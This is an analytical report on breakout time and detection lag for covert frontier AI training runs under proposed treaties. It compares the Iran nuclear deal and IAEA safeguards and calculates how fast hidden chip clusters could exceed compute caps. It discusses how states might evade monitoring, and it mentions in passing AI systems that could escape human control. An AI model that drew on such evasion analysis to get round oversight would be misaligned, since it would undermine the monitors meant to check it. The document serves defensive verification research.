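# Breakout time and detection lag for covert frontier AI training runs

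## What breakout time and detection lag mean for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at any given time, and several research groups have proposed that states limit its development by treaty. *Breakout time* is the time a state would need to get from what such a treaty permits to what it forbids. The term comes from nuclear arms control. The negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran wanted to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. *Detection lag* is the time from the start of a violation until monitors have evidence they are willing to act on. *Response time* is the time from then until a countermeasure takes effect.

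An agreement protects its parties only if the monitors' two delays, added together, are shorter than the breakout time:

**detection lag + response time < breakout time**

If monitors need eight months to find a hidden project and three more to stop it, a project that takes ten months succeeds. Subtracting the response time from the breakout time gives the *response window*, which is how long monitors have to find the project and still stop it. Here it is seven months, so finding the project at eight months is too late. Breakout time and detection lag must be counted from the same event. This is easy to get wrong because a violator's work starts long before training does.

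The reasoning reached AI through Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), a study of how states have checked each other's compliance with nuclear agreements. Baker argued that states must be able to catch cheating quickly and reliably, and that weak verification does less to deter cheating and tempts a state to cheat first for fear that others will. Baker was cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying rules on chip-intensive AI development would shrink to ones that states had already managed in nuclear arms control. A year later, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) specified that "early" warning means detecting a breach before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

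As of December 2026, no binding agreement between states limits AI training. Presidents Trump and Xi had an obvious opportunity to make one at their Washington summit in late September. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents but made no major breakthroughs. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quoted the US Trade Representative as confirming "no specific new AI developments". Every estimate of breakout time for AI therefore starts from a proposed or hypothetical limit.

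### Why monitors would count chips

A training run is the long computation that adjusts the numbers inside an AI model, its weights, until the model performs well on a large body of data. The usual measure of its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP (for "floating-point operations"). Wasil and colleagues put the largest systems of 2024 at roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A *compute cap* is a legal limit on the FLOP of a training run or on the chips that anyone may hold in one place. A cap on runs allows a large data center but limits the training its owner can do there, whereas a cap on chips forbids the data center itself, even if it stands idle.

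Either way, the cap is a proxy for capability, which is the parties' real concern. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, so a cap that was safe when the parties signed it can become too high. Baker suggested updating the threshold for this reason. However, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) pointed out in *How to Catch a GPU* that lowering it would let more actors break the agreement, and with smaller facilities that are harder to find.

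Chips are easier to track than FLOP, which nobody can count from outside a building. Each chip can do only so many operations a second, so the number of chips a cheater holds limits how much it can compute in a given time. Baker noted that ideas and data, the other ingredients of AI progress, are harder to track. Chips also come from a narrow supply chain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits; one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips; and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at those few plants could follow new chips from the day of manufacture.

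In Baker's comparison with nuclear materials, this concentration makes AI easier to monitor, since uranium sources and nuclear facilities are much more scattered. But enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, while computation leaves no such residue. Tracking new chips also doesn't help locate the ones already sold.

### The violator's timeline and the monitors' timeline

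| The violator | The monitors |
|---|---|
| Obtains chips | Get a first sign |
| Prepares a site, with power and cooling | Confirm it |
| Experiments at small scale | Decide whether it justifies action |
| Trains the model | Act, and wait for the action to take effect |
| Refines the model and puts it to use | |

The rows do not correspond in time. The first sign of a violation might appear while the violator is still acquiring chips, or only once the finished model is in use.

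Site preparation can take longer than training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware: the fastest builders of a frontier data center so far needed about four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site allows twelve. Those companies built openly, and a state trying to keep its site secret would probably be slower, though one that already had a suitable building and power supply could skip much of the work. Developers then run experiments to test designs with little computing before they commit months of it to one design.

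The end of training matters more for AI than the table suggests. A model's weights are a file, so once the run is over, its owner can copy them elsewhere and keep the model even if the data center is closed. Monitors who want to prevent a covert run from producing a model, rather than only punish it afterward, have to act before training ends.

Wasil and colleagues list satellite and infrared images, electricity use, customs records, large financial transactions and whistleblowers as possible sources of a first sign for monitors. These signs are usually only suggestive, so nuclear agreements let inspectors ask for explanations and sometimes visit suspect sites. These inquiries can take a long time. Baker found that for 2021 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, was still evaluating whether undeclared nuclear activity existed in 60 of the 132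 states under its stronger inspection rules. The IAEA reports serious cases to the United Nations, and member states then make the political decision about how to respond. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, specifies no penalties.

The IAEA inspects known nuclear stocks every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to try to discover a diversion before anyone could finish a weapon from it. For the most sensitive material its standard is a 90% chance of detection, which shows that detection lag is probabilistic rather than fixed. Critics quoted by Baker say the intervals are out of date because enrichment is much faster now than when the agency chose them. A similar schedule for AI would also become outdated, probably sooner, as chips and algorithms improve.

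Slow detection can still come in time, however, if breakout is even slower. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. When Russia began developing a banned missile, the United States took about five years to accuse it publicly. But Russia seems to have needed another two years to finish testing, and five years after the accusation it had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. Baker concluded that the United States had probably found out before the violation gave Russia a substantial strategic advantage. A five-year detection lag would be far too long for a training run that takes a few months.

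### Open and covert breakout

In an *open breakout*, a state uses facilities that monitors already know about. It might expel the inspectors and start a forbidden run on chips it had declared. Detection lag is then close to zero, but the violator already has its chips, power and staff in place, so stopping the run depends almost entirely on how fast other states respond.

A treaty can give its other members more time to respond by requiring notice before withdrawal, though this only restrains a state that gives notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, would require twelve months' notice, as the Outer Space Treaty does. During those months the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters, and after leaving it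 would still face "protective actions" if credible evidence showed that it was working toward superintelligence. Shorter notice periods are not unusual. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that a four-month period would fall at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

A *covert breakout* relies on hidden facilities. It is usually slower, because the violator has to assemble chips and a site without attracting attention, but the detection lag may be long. Hidden facilities have been the main problem in the nuclear record. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, which the safeguards failed to reveal because they were not designed to detect undeclared sites.

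AI chips leave an uncertain amount of room for the same thing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the remaining 4.5 million belong to smaller companies whose names are known, and about 1.1 million are attributed to China as a whole. That leaves between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips with no known owner. Most of these are presumably in ordinary use, but monitors could not rule out that some are being used for a covert training run.

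In an intermediate case, the operator of a declared data center carries out a forbidden run and passes it off as permitted work. Inspectors then know where the chips are but have to establish what they are computing. Wasil and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from finding secret data centers, and it needs different tools.

### Three meanings of "breakout time"

Discussions of AI agreements measure breakout in three ways, and the differences are large enough to reverse a verdict.

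The narrowest measure is the length of a single forbidden training run, from when the chips begin work to when the run is complete. Its advantage is that anyone can calculate it by dividing the run's total FLOP by the number of operations the chips perform each second.

A broader measure of breakout time is how long it takes to get from the best model the agreement allows to a dangerous one, such as a system that could escape human control or help someone cause mass casualties. This may take several training runs, plus research whose length nobody can calculate in advance. One 2026 proposal would set the limits of a pause so that this time is at least two to three years. Barnett and Scher (2025) warned in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, that breakout times could become very short, even with limited computing power, once AI systems can automate AI research.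 If so, the permitted models themselves shorten the breakout time, which has no real parallel in uranium enrichment.

The remaining measure is *catch-up time*, the time a follower advancing in secret needs to reach the level at which the leader paused. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a formal model around it. Catch-up time depends on the follower's position relative to the leader, so a follower can catch up without building anything dangerous in itself.

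An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Countries A and B agree that no training run may exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. B, whose best model is somewhat behind A's, has a working secret data center with the computing power of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 50,000 *H100-equivalents*. If each delivers 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the site performs 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>. A forbidden run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP then takes ten million seconds, a little under four months. After another four months of refinement, B's model matches the one at which A stopped. A dangerous system would take more research and a second, larger run, and B would reach it 18 months after the start of the first run. A's monitors need six months from the start of the first run to gather evidence they will act on, and A's response takes another three months to have an effect, for a total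 of nine months.

| What "breakout time" measures | Breakout time | Against nine months |
|---|---|---|
| One forbidden run | 4 months | Fails by five months |
| Catching up with the paused rival | 8 months | Fails by one month |
| Reaching dangerous capability | 18 months | Passes with nine months to spare |

Two officials in A could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether this agreement is sound or worthless, if one is mainly concerned about catastrophe and the other about losing the lead. If A cut its response time from three months to one, the total would fall to seven months and the agreement would pass the catch-up test as well, but B would still finish its first run undisturbed. If B had twice as many chips, that run would take under two months. It is harder to estimate how much sooner B would then reach dangerous capability, because research does not speed up in proportion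 to chips.

The example measures both breakout time and detection lag from the first day of training. This favors B because it leaves out the months B spent acquiring 50,000 chips and powering a building to run them. If A's monitors had noticed signs of these preparations, they could have had their evidence before training began, and a three-month response would then have stopped even the four-month run.

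## The nuclear record: how the one-year figure was set and how it fared

The 2015 deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, is the clearest case of negotiators choosing a breakout time and deriving an agreement's terms from it. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), the American team had instructions to lengthen Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. Breakout time here means how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, starting with the uranium and equipment it has at the time. Building the bomb itself would take longer.

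### How the calculation works

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and weapons designers want it to be about 90%. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. One centrifuge separates very little, so engineers connect many in groups called cascades. They measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* relates to both the amount of material processed and the degree of enrichment.

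An earlier analysis from the Washington Institute supplies the constants. The IAEA counts about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one weapon, and producing that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, had been delivering between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year, and most estimates use 1. The rest is division:

**breakout time = (work one bomb requires − work already done on the stockpile) ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each)**

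The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1s. If Iran had no stockpile, those machines would need just under twelve months to do 5,000 SWU. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* also gives a year for 5,060 machines, 10 months for the 6,104 that Iran could keep installed, and 6.8 months for the 9,000 it was running in October 2015.

The permitted stockpile shortens the enrichment work to about ten months. Iran could keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%. About 203 kg of that is uranium, of which 7.4 kg is uranium-235, compared with the 25 kg in one bomb. Making this stock takes roughly 800 SWU, which Iran would already have done, leaving about 4,200 SWU. Engineers would also have to rearrange the centrifuges, because cascades built to make reactor fuel are badly suited to making weapons-grade uranium.

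*Coming Up Short* applies the same limits month by month and assumes that Iran would also install about 340 extra machines each month. Iran then has enough 3.67% uranium for a bomb after seven months and needs just under two more months to enrich it to 90%. Adding time to rearrange the cascades brings the total closer to a year, though the author admits to "some hand-waving" on this step. The one-year figure was therefore a rounded estimate that included a rough allowance for engineering as well as the calculated enrichment time.

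Before the deal, Iran had more centrifuges, but the larger difference was its stockpile. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran had enough 3.67% uranium to make half a dozen weapons after further enrichment. It could skip the long early stage and do only the last 1,000 SWU or so.

| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
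|---|---|---|
| IR-1 centrifuges enriching | about 9,000 | 5,060 |
| Low-enriched uranium held | enough for about six bombs | less than a third of one bomb's worth |
| Work left for one bomb | about 1,000 SWU | about 4,200 SWU |
| Time spent enriching | about 6 weeks | about 10 months |
| Obama administration's estimate | 2 to 3 months | about 12 months |

Defense One gives a shorter breakout time, "on the order of weeks", for the start of the negotiations. Iran then also had uranium enriched to 20%, which is much closer to weapons grade than the rest of its stockpile. Under an interim agreement of November 2013, Iran stopped making this material and diluted or converted what it had, and the breakout time grew before the main deal was reached.

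The table also shows why negotiators had room to bargain. They could allow more centrifuges in exchange for a smaller stockpile, or the reverse, and still reach a one-year breakout time.

### What the year leaves out

Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, shape it and build an explosive device around it. In 2022, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* estimated that Iran could test a device underground or field a crude weapon within six months, and put a warhead on a missile in a year or two. The breakout figure excludes this time because monitors can't rely on it. Enrichment takes place in large halls where inspectors can take measurements, but a small team that has the material can work on a weapon almost anywhere.

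The calculation also assumes that Iran would use all its centrifuges and uranium, including those under inspection, so it describes an open breakout. Defense One noted that a breakout using only secret sites would take much longer. Nobody could calculate that time, because it would depend on the equipment and material Iran was hiding.

### How much of the year the monitors would use

The IAEA based its intervals of one, three and twelve months on how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into a weapon component.

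| Material | Assumed time to convert it | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, or uranium enriched to 20% or more | about 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural uranium, or uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3 to 12 months | 12 months |

In the top row, the goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state could in principle finish the conversion between two scheduled inspections. Under the Iran deal, which was much stricter, inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily, and instruments there measured the enrichment level continuously. Inspectors would probably have detected an open breakout within days.

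Suspected secret sites were harder to inspect. If Iran refused access to one, it and the IAEA had 14 days to settle the matter. A commission of the deal's members then had seven days to decide, and Iran had three more to comply, for a total of 24 days. Critics attacked this delay at the time. The delay matters less for enrichment, which leaves telltale particles, than for small-scale weapons work.

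The penalty was the return of United Nations sanctions, known as *snapback*. A member that believed Iran was in serious breach first had to go through a dispute process of up to 35 days. It could then notify the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member of the Council could veto that vote, so Iran's friends there could not block the sanctions.

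The 24, 35 and 30 days add up to 89 days, or about three months of a twelve-month breakout. The remaining nine months or so must cover everything else, including two large items: the time monitors take to suspect something and the time restored sanctions take to change Iran's behavior. A legal decision to restore sanctions doesn't by itself stop enrichment, so the response time ends only when Iran stops or someone stops it by force.

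During the Cold War, American officials developed a standard for monitoring systems, which they called *effective verification*. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, gave the best-known definition to the Senate in 1988. Verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. This standard tolerates small undetected violations. A few hidden missiles made little difference between two countries with thousands of warheads each, so detection within five years could be soon enough in the missile case that Baker examined. The standard is far more demanding when applied to a country with no bomb, because its first one is already militarily significant.

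*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns AI researchers against confusing IAEA safeguards with arms control verification. Safeguards check that a civilian nuclear program stays civilian. Arms control verification lets states check one another against limits they have negotiated, and its form varies from treaty to treaty. The Iran deal borrowed from both, since IAEA inspectors checked compliance with limits that Iran had negotiated with rival powers. A treaty on AI training would probably need a similar mixture, with something like safeguards for civilian data centers and rival states judging which violations matter.

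### From one year to zero

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in mid-2019, starting with the 300 kg cap. By late February 2020, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* put the breakout time at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. It also said Iran would soon have enough low-enriched uranium to use a shorter enrichment process, which would cut the time further.

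Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. According to The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022), its enrichment capacity also rose within one reporting period from 12,600 to 16,600 SWU a year, more than three times the capacity of the deal's 5,060 centrifuges.

Enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the effort needed to reach the 90% level used in bombs. More than 60% of the effort goes into the first step, from natural uranium to 3.67%, because centrifuges process the most material at that stage. Uranium at 60% can also fuel a crude bomb without further enrichment. The Institute put Iran's breakout time at zero in 2022 because Iran had enough 60% uranium that it no longer had to wait for fissile material.

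Inspectors reported this decline stage by stage, although Iran restricted some of their monitoring from 2021. They detected the main violations almost immediately. Iran's breakout time still fell to zero about three years after its first breaches, despite sanctions, sabotage and several rounds of talks. Early detection gave other governments time to act, but they did not find a response that worked.

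### What happens to the estimate without inspectors

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the other enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, and inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of United Nations sanctions, which returned a month later. Iran declared the deal over on October 18.

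A new war began on February 28, 2026, and strikes hit nuclear facilities again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). About three months later, President Trump offered to work with Iran to retrieve and destroy its highly enriched uranium if the two countries reached a deal, according to a report carried by the Carnegie Endowment. In September, Russia and China ended the mandate for independent monitoring of the sanctions, according to an item in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News September 22, 2026*.

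The IAEA still had no access in November. It was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect. The agency didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported. On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

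As a result, the breakout calculation lacks current inputs. The last estimate of the 60% stockpile is 440.9 kg, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. But EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that this estimate dates from June 13, 2025, and that the IAEA can't establish the stockpile's present size, composition or location. If Iran can reach the material and has even a small working enrichment plant, it could have weapons-grade uranium in weeks. If it can't reach the material and its centrifuges are gone, it would first have to rebuild its enrichment industry, which could take years.

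In early 2020, the Institute's range of uncertainty about Iran's breakout time was only six weeks wide. The strikes may well have lengthened the true breakout time, but they also removed the people who could have measured it. Detection lag is now just as uncertain, because nobody is at the known sites to notice a change. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the lack of information a "serious proliferation concern" (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA's Grossi*).

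### How long hidden sites went unnoticed

The one-year figure applied to sites that inspectors could see. The record on hidden sites consists of a few cases with approximate dates.

| Site | Construction began | Discovery | Lag | First operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona reactor, Israel | early 1958 | late 1960 | nearly 3 years | about 1963 |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | about 2000 | August 2002 | about 2 years | 2006 |
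| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | about 2006 | September 2009 | about 3 years | 2011 |

The table defines "discovery" differently for different sites. For Dimona, it is when American intelligence concluded that Israel was building a reactor, although American spy planes had photographed the construction much earlier. For the Iranian sites, it is public disclosure, by an Iranian opposition group for Natanz and by President Obama for Fordow. Western intelligence agencies had good evidence about Fordow before then, so the lag in the table is the time until other governments could act on it together.

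In all three cases, outsiders found the site at least two years before it began operating. That margin reflects slow nuclear construction more than fast detection. A two-year detection lag is harmless for a plant that takes five years to build and start, but not for an AI data center built in months.

The table also leaves out sites that nobody found, and it covers only large buildings. Iran began its centrifuge research in 1985, and the IAEA did not learn its extent until 2003, 18 years later. Finding a site early did not guarantee that anyone would stop it. Israel told the United States that Dimona was for peaceful purposes, and American inspectors visited several times during the 1960s, but Israel is believed to have had a bomb by 1967.

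### The argument over the one-year target

Several objections to the target concerned its inputs. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), published during the negotiations, argued that the United States was not demanding inspections intrusive enough to rule out a stock of undeclared centrifuges. If Iran had 5,000 undeclared IR-1s, the breakout time would have been halved. The final deal addressed part of this objection by giving inspectors 20 years of surveillance over the workshops that made centrifuge parts and 25 years over uranium production. Iran would then have needed secret supplies of both centrifuges and uranium to run a secret plant. The surveillance did not account for centrifuges that Iran might have hidden before it began.

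Skeptics also doubted that an IR-1 would stay at 1 SWU a year. A 25% improvement would cut the breakout time to nine or ten months. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* defended the assumption by arguing that Iran had wanted to build up a large stock quickly and present the world with a fait accompli, so it had no reason to run its centrifuges below capacity for years. The argument is reasonable, and 1 SWU could also have been an overestimate. At 0.75 SWU, the bottom of the observed range, 5,060 machines would need about 16 months to enrich enough natural uranium for a bomb.

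The limits were also temporary. The cap on centrifuges was to last ten years and the cap on the stockpile fifteen, and Iran planned to bring in more powerful centrifuges between those dates. Obama conceded in 2015 that by about the deal's thirteenth year, the breakout time could shrink almost to zero. The deal's defenders argued that a decade or more of delay was worth having, and that many of the inspections would outlast the caps. The dispute became moot when the deal collapsed, well before most of its limits were due to expire.

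A more basic objection is that a one-year breakout time at inspected sites protects against something Iran was unlikely to do. A government that wanted a bomb would probably build secret facilities, as Iran had already done twice, rather than race for a year in front of inspectors. Defenders replied that the target was meant less as a forecast than as a way to close the easier route. They argued that making the declared route too slow to succeed left Iran with the covert one, which takes longer still and risks discovery at every stage of supply. This reply holds only if monitors have a good chance of discovering the covert route, so the one-year target depended on their ability to do so.

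### What carries over to AI

The use of a physical bottleneck carries over best from nuclear controls to AI. A 2024 comparison in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called this the one fortunate similarity between the two technologies. *AI Breakout Time*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, points out that centrifuge parts usually have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier, whereas the most advanced chips all depend on the roughly 60 lithography machines that ASML makes each year.

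The same proposal would let negotiators trade one limit against another, as they did with Iran. A pause that permits a stronger model but fewer chips could have the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and twice the chips. The permitted model is comparable to the uranium stockpile because both reduce the work left to reach the forbidden result.

However, AI has no equivalent of the 5,000 SWU figure. Physics determines how much enrichment work a bomb's worth of uranium requires, and both sides in the Iran talks could check the calculation. Nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model would take, and the number keeps falling. *AI Breakout Time* handles this with a wide margin, preferring to aim for three years and get one rather than aim for one year and get four months. That is a sensible way to treat an uncertain estimate, though it is unclear where the three-year figure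 comes from, beyond the author's sense of how slowly institutions react.

The deal bound a country that had no bomb and limited it to a stockpile too small to make one. An AI agreement would also start from a different position, with millions of chips already sold and powerful models already in use. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that access to AI is inherently harder to restrict than access to fissile material. This objection applies much less to limits on computing than to limits on who has a given model, because a state can copy a model's weights in an afternoon but can't copy a chip.

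Panda and McKeon are wary of the nuclear analogy in general but think verification is one area where it helps. In their reading, the obstacles to nuclear verification have been more political than technical. The Iran deal supports this. The calculation of breakout time was about as good as such calculations get, and the inspectors saw most of what they needed. The deal failed because one party left it and the others could not agree on terms that would bring Iran back. *AI Breakout Time* treats such causes as largely external to the design, but an AI treaty would face them too. A breakout time of any length is useful only if governments are prepared to act within it.

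Feedback is the difference that most affects the breakout calculation. A uranium stockpile reduces the remaining work by an amount anyone can compute in advance, but it doesn't make the centrifuges run faster. A permitted AI model close to the limit would reduce the work needed to build a forbidden one and also help a violator do that work faster by assisting with the research.

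## Calculations of how long a prohibited training run takes

The length of a single forbidden run comes from a division much like the one for Iran's centrifuges:

**training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)**

Peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. For an Nvidia H100, it is 990 trillion operations a second on numbers stored in 16 bits, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. Training never reaches this speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second.

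The total FLOP depends on the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Training takes about six operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). INTELLECT-1, an example in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), has 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

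| Total FLOP | H100 chips | Training time at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 | about 5 years |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 660,000 | 4.4 days |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 100,000 | 145 days |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 660,000 | 22 days |

The 660,000 figure is one estimate of how many H100-equivalents smugglers have moved. The last two rows use the largest known training run, which according to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Some newer models probably used more, but developers rarely publish these figures.

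GPT-4 offers a rough check on the formula. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis of leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as good as an A100, so this was equivalent to about 8,300 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, they would have performed 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Epoch AI treats 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> as similar in scale to GPT-4, which would put the chips at about 30% of peak speed. The two percentages are close enough for an estimate of breakout time.

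The formula is less reliable for very large clusters. Chips have to exchange results throughout a run, and the more chips share the work, the less each one computes between exchanges. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with present technology a three-month run can't efficiently exceed about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, because beyond that scale moving the data begins to take longer than the arithmetic. A 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run is much smaller, but dividing it among 660,000 chips would also leave each chip little to compute between exchanges, so the run would probably take longer than 4.4 days.

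### MIRI's limits and the time they buy

The draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets its limits at the low end of this range. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It also bans *post-training* (further training of a finished model) above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and this ban covers all models that existed before the treaty. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few individuals would break this rule by accident.

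The 16-chip limit determines how quickly someone could reach the other limits without declaring anything:

| Limit | FLOP | 16 H100s, MIRI's assumptions | 16 H100s, 16-bit at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10<sup>22</sup> | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| Post-training ban | 10<sup>23</sup> | 73 days | 6 months |
| Training ban | 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 years | 5 years |

MIRI's times are shorter because it assumes the chips work with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, and achieve 50% of their peak speed. MIRI calls these assumptions "realistic but optimistic", which is appropriate because a treaty should account for a competent violator. The treaty counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer can't fit a larger run under the cap by using less precise numbers.

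This protection requires both caps. Without a cap on clusters, a company could lawfully assemble 100,000 chips out of the inspectors' sight, and by the formula those chips would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in seven hours. The owner of a declared cluster could carry out a training run of any size if runs were not capped. With both caps, the breakout time, in the narrow sense of the time needed for one prohibited run, equals the cap on runs divided by the computing speed of the largest cluster that may go undeclared. Halving the permitted size of that cluster to eight H100s, which MIRI mentions as a possible revision, would double the time to between four and ten years.

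This assumes that the violator obeys the cluster limit while breaking the training limit, but a state that wanted a forbidden model would more likely break both. With 1,000 hidden chips, costing about $31 million at 2025 prices, it could exceed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a month. MIRI is unsure whether monitors would find a cluster of that size.

The low cap makes this less serious. MIRI chose 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP because it expects models trained at that scale with 2025 methods to be harmless. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that much compute. The same 1,000 chips would need 40 years to repeat a run the size of Grok 4's. The cap therefore protects mainly by leaving a gap of unknown size between the first illegal run and the first dangerous one.

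The times are also far shorter inside declared facilities. The largest known AI data center, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. In theory, it could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in an hour. A run that small couldn't keep so many chips busy, so it would take longer, but it would still finish long before other governments could respond. There, the treaty depends on inspectors checking the code before a run starts and on other states being able to disable the chips. This is partly why MIRI wants chips consolidated in a limited number of facilities.

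A stricter treaty could require states to dismantle the chips. MIRI acknowledges the objection that leaving them in existence makes breakout too quick. If states decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needs to create superintelligence. MIRI decided against this to keep the benefits of current AI, and relies on monitoring and enforcement instead.

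### The work before and after the main run

For a state starting without chips or a site, the main run may be one of the shorter stages of a covert project. The state first has to obtain the chips, and no formula can predict how long that takes because it depends on sellers, smugglers and customs officers. The site is easier to estimate. The New Carlisle site needs about 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost about $35 billion, or 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At the same ratios, a site for 100,000 H100s would need 160 megawatts and cost $5 billion, and one for 1,000 would need 1.6 megawatts and cost $50 million. The fastest frontier sites took about four months to build, though a small one might take much less.

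Preparing training data also takes time, though little of that time is spent on AI chips. Microsoft AI (2026) says it processed web pages, books, academic papers and other sources entirely in-house for its model MAI-Thinking-1, without using any open-source training datasets. A state could do similar work in advance on ordinary computers, or save time by using a dataset that someone else had already prepared. Developers publish hardly anything about how long this stage takes.

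Experiments compete with the main run for the same chips. At the time of Transformer's article, Epoch researcher Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips and that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would need at least 200,000, probably more. He thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" for the company to use half its chips on one run for three months, because it needed them for experiments and serving customers. Transformer cites an estimate that serving customers took 44% of OpenAI's computing, leaving 56% for experiments and training together.

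A covert project has no customers, so it could use nearly all its chips for research and training. A hidden cluster could therefore do more of both than a commercial cluster of the same size. But the project also has to use some of its computing for experiments, including ones that fail. If its experiments take as much computing as its main run, the 29 days in the table become 58, and if they take three times as much, the total is nearly four months.

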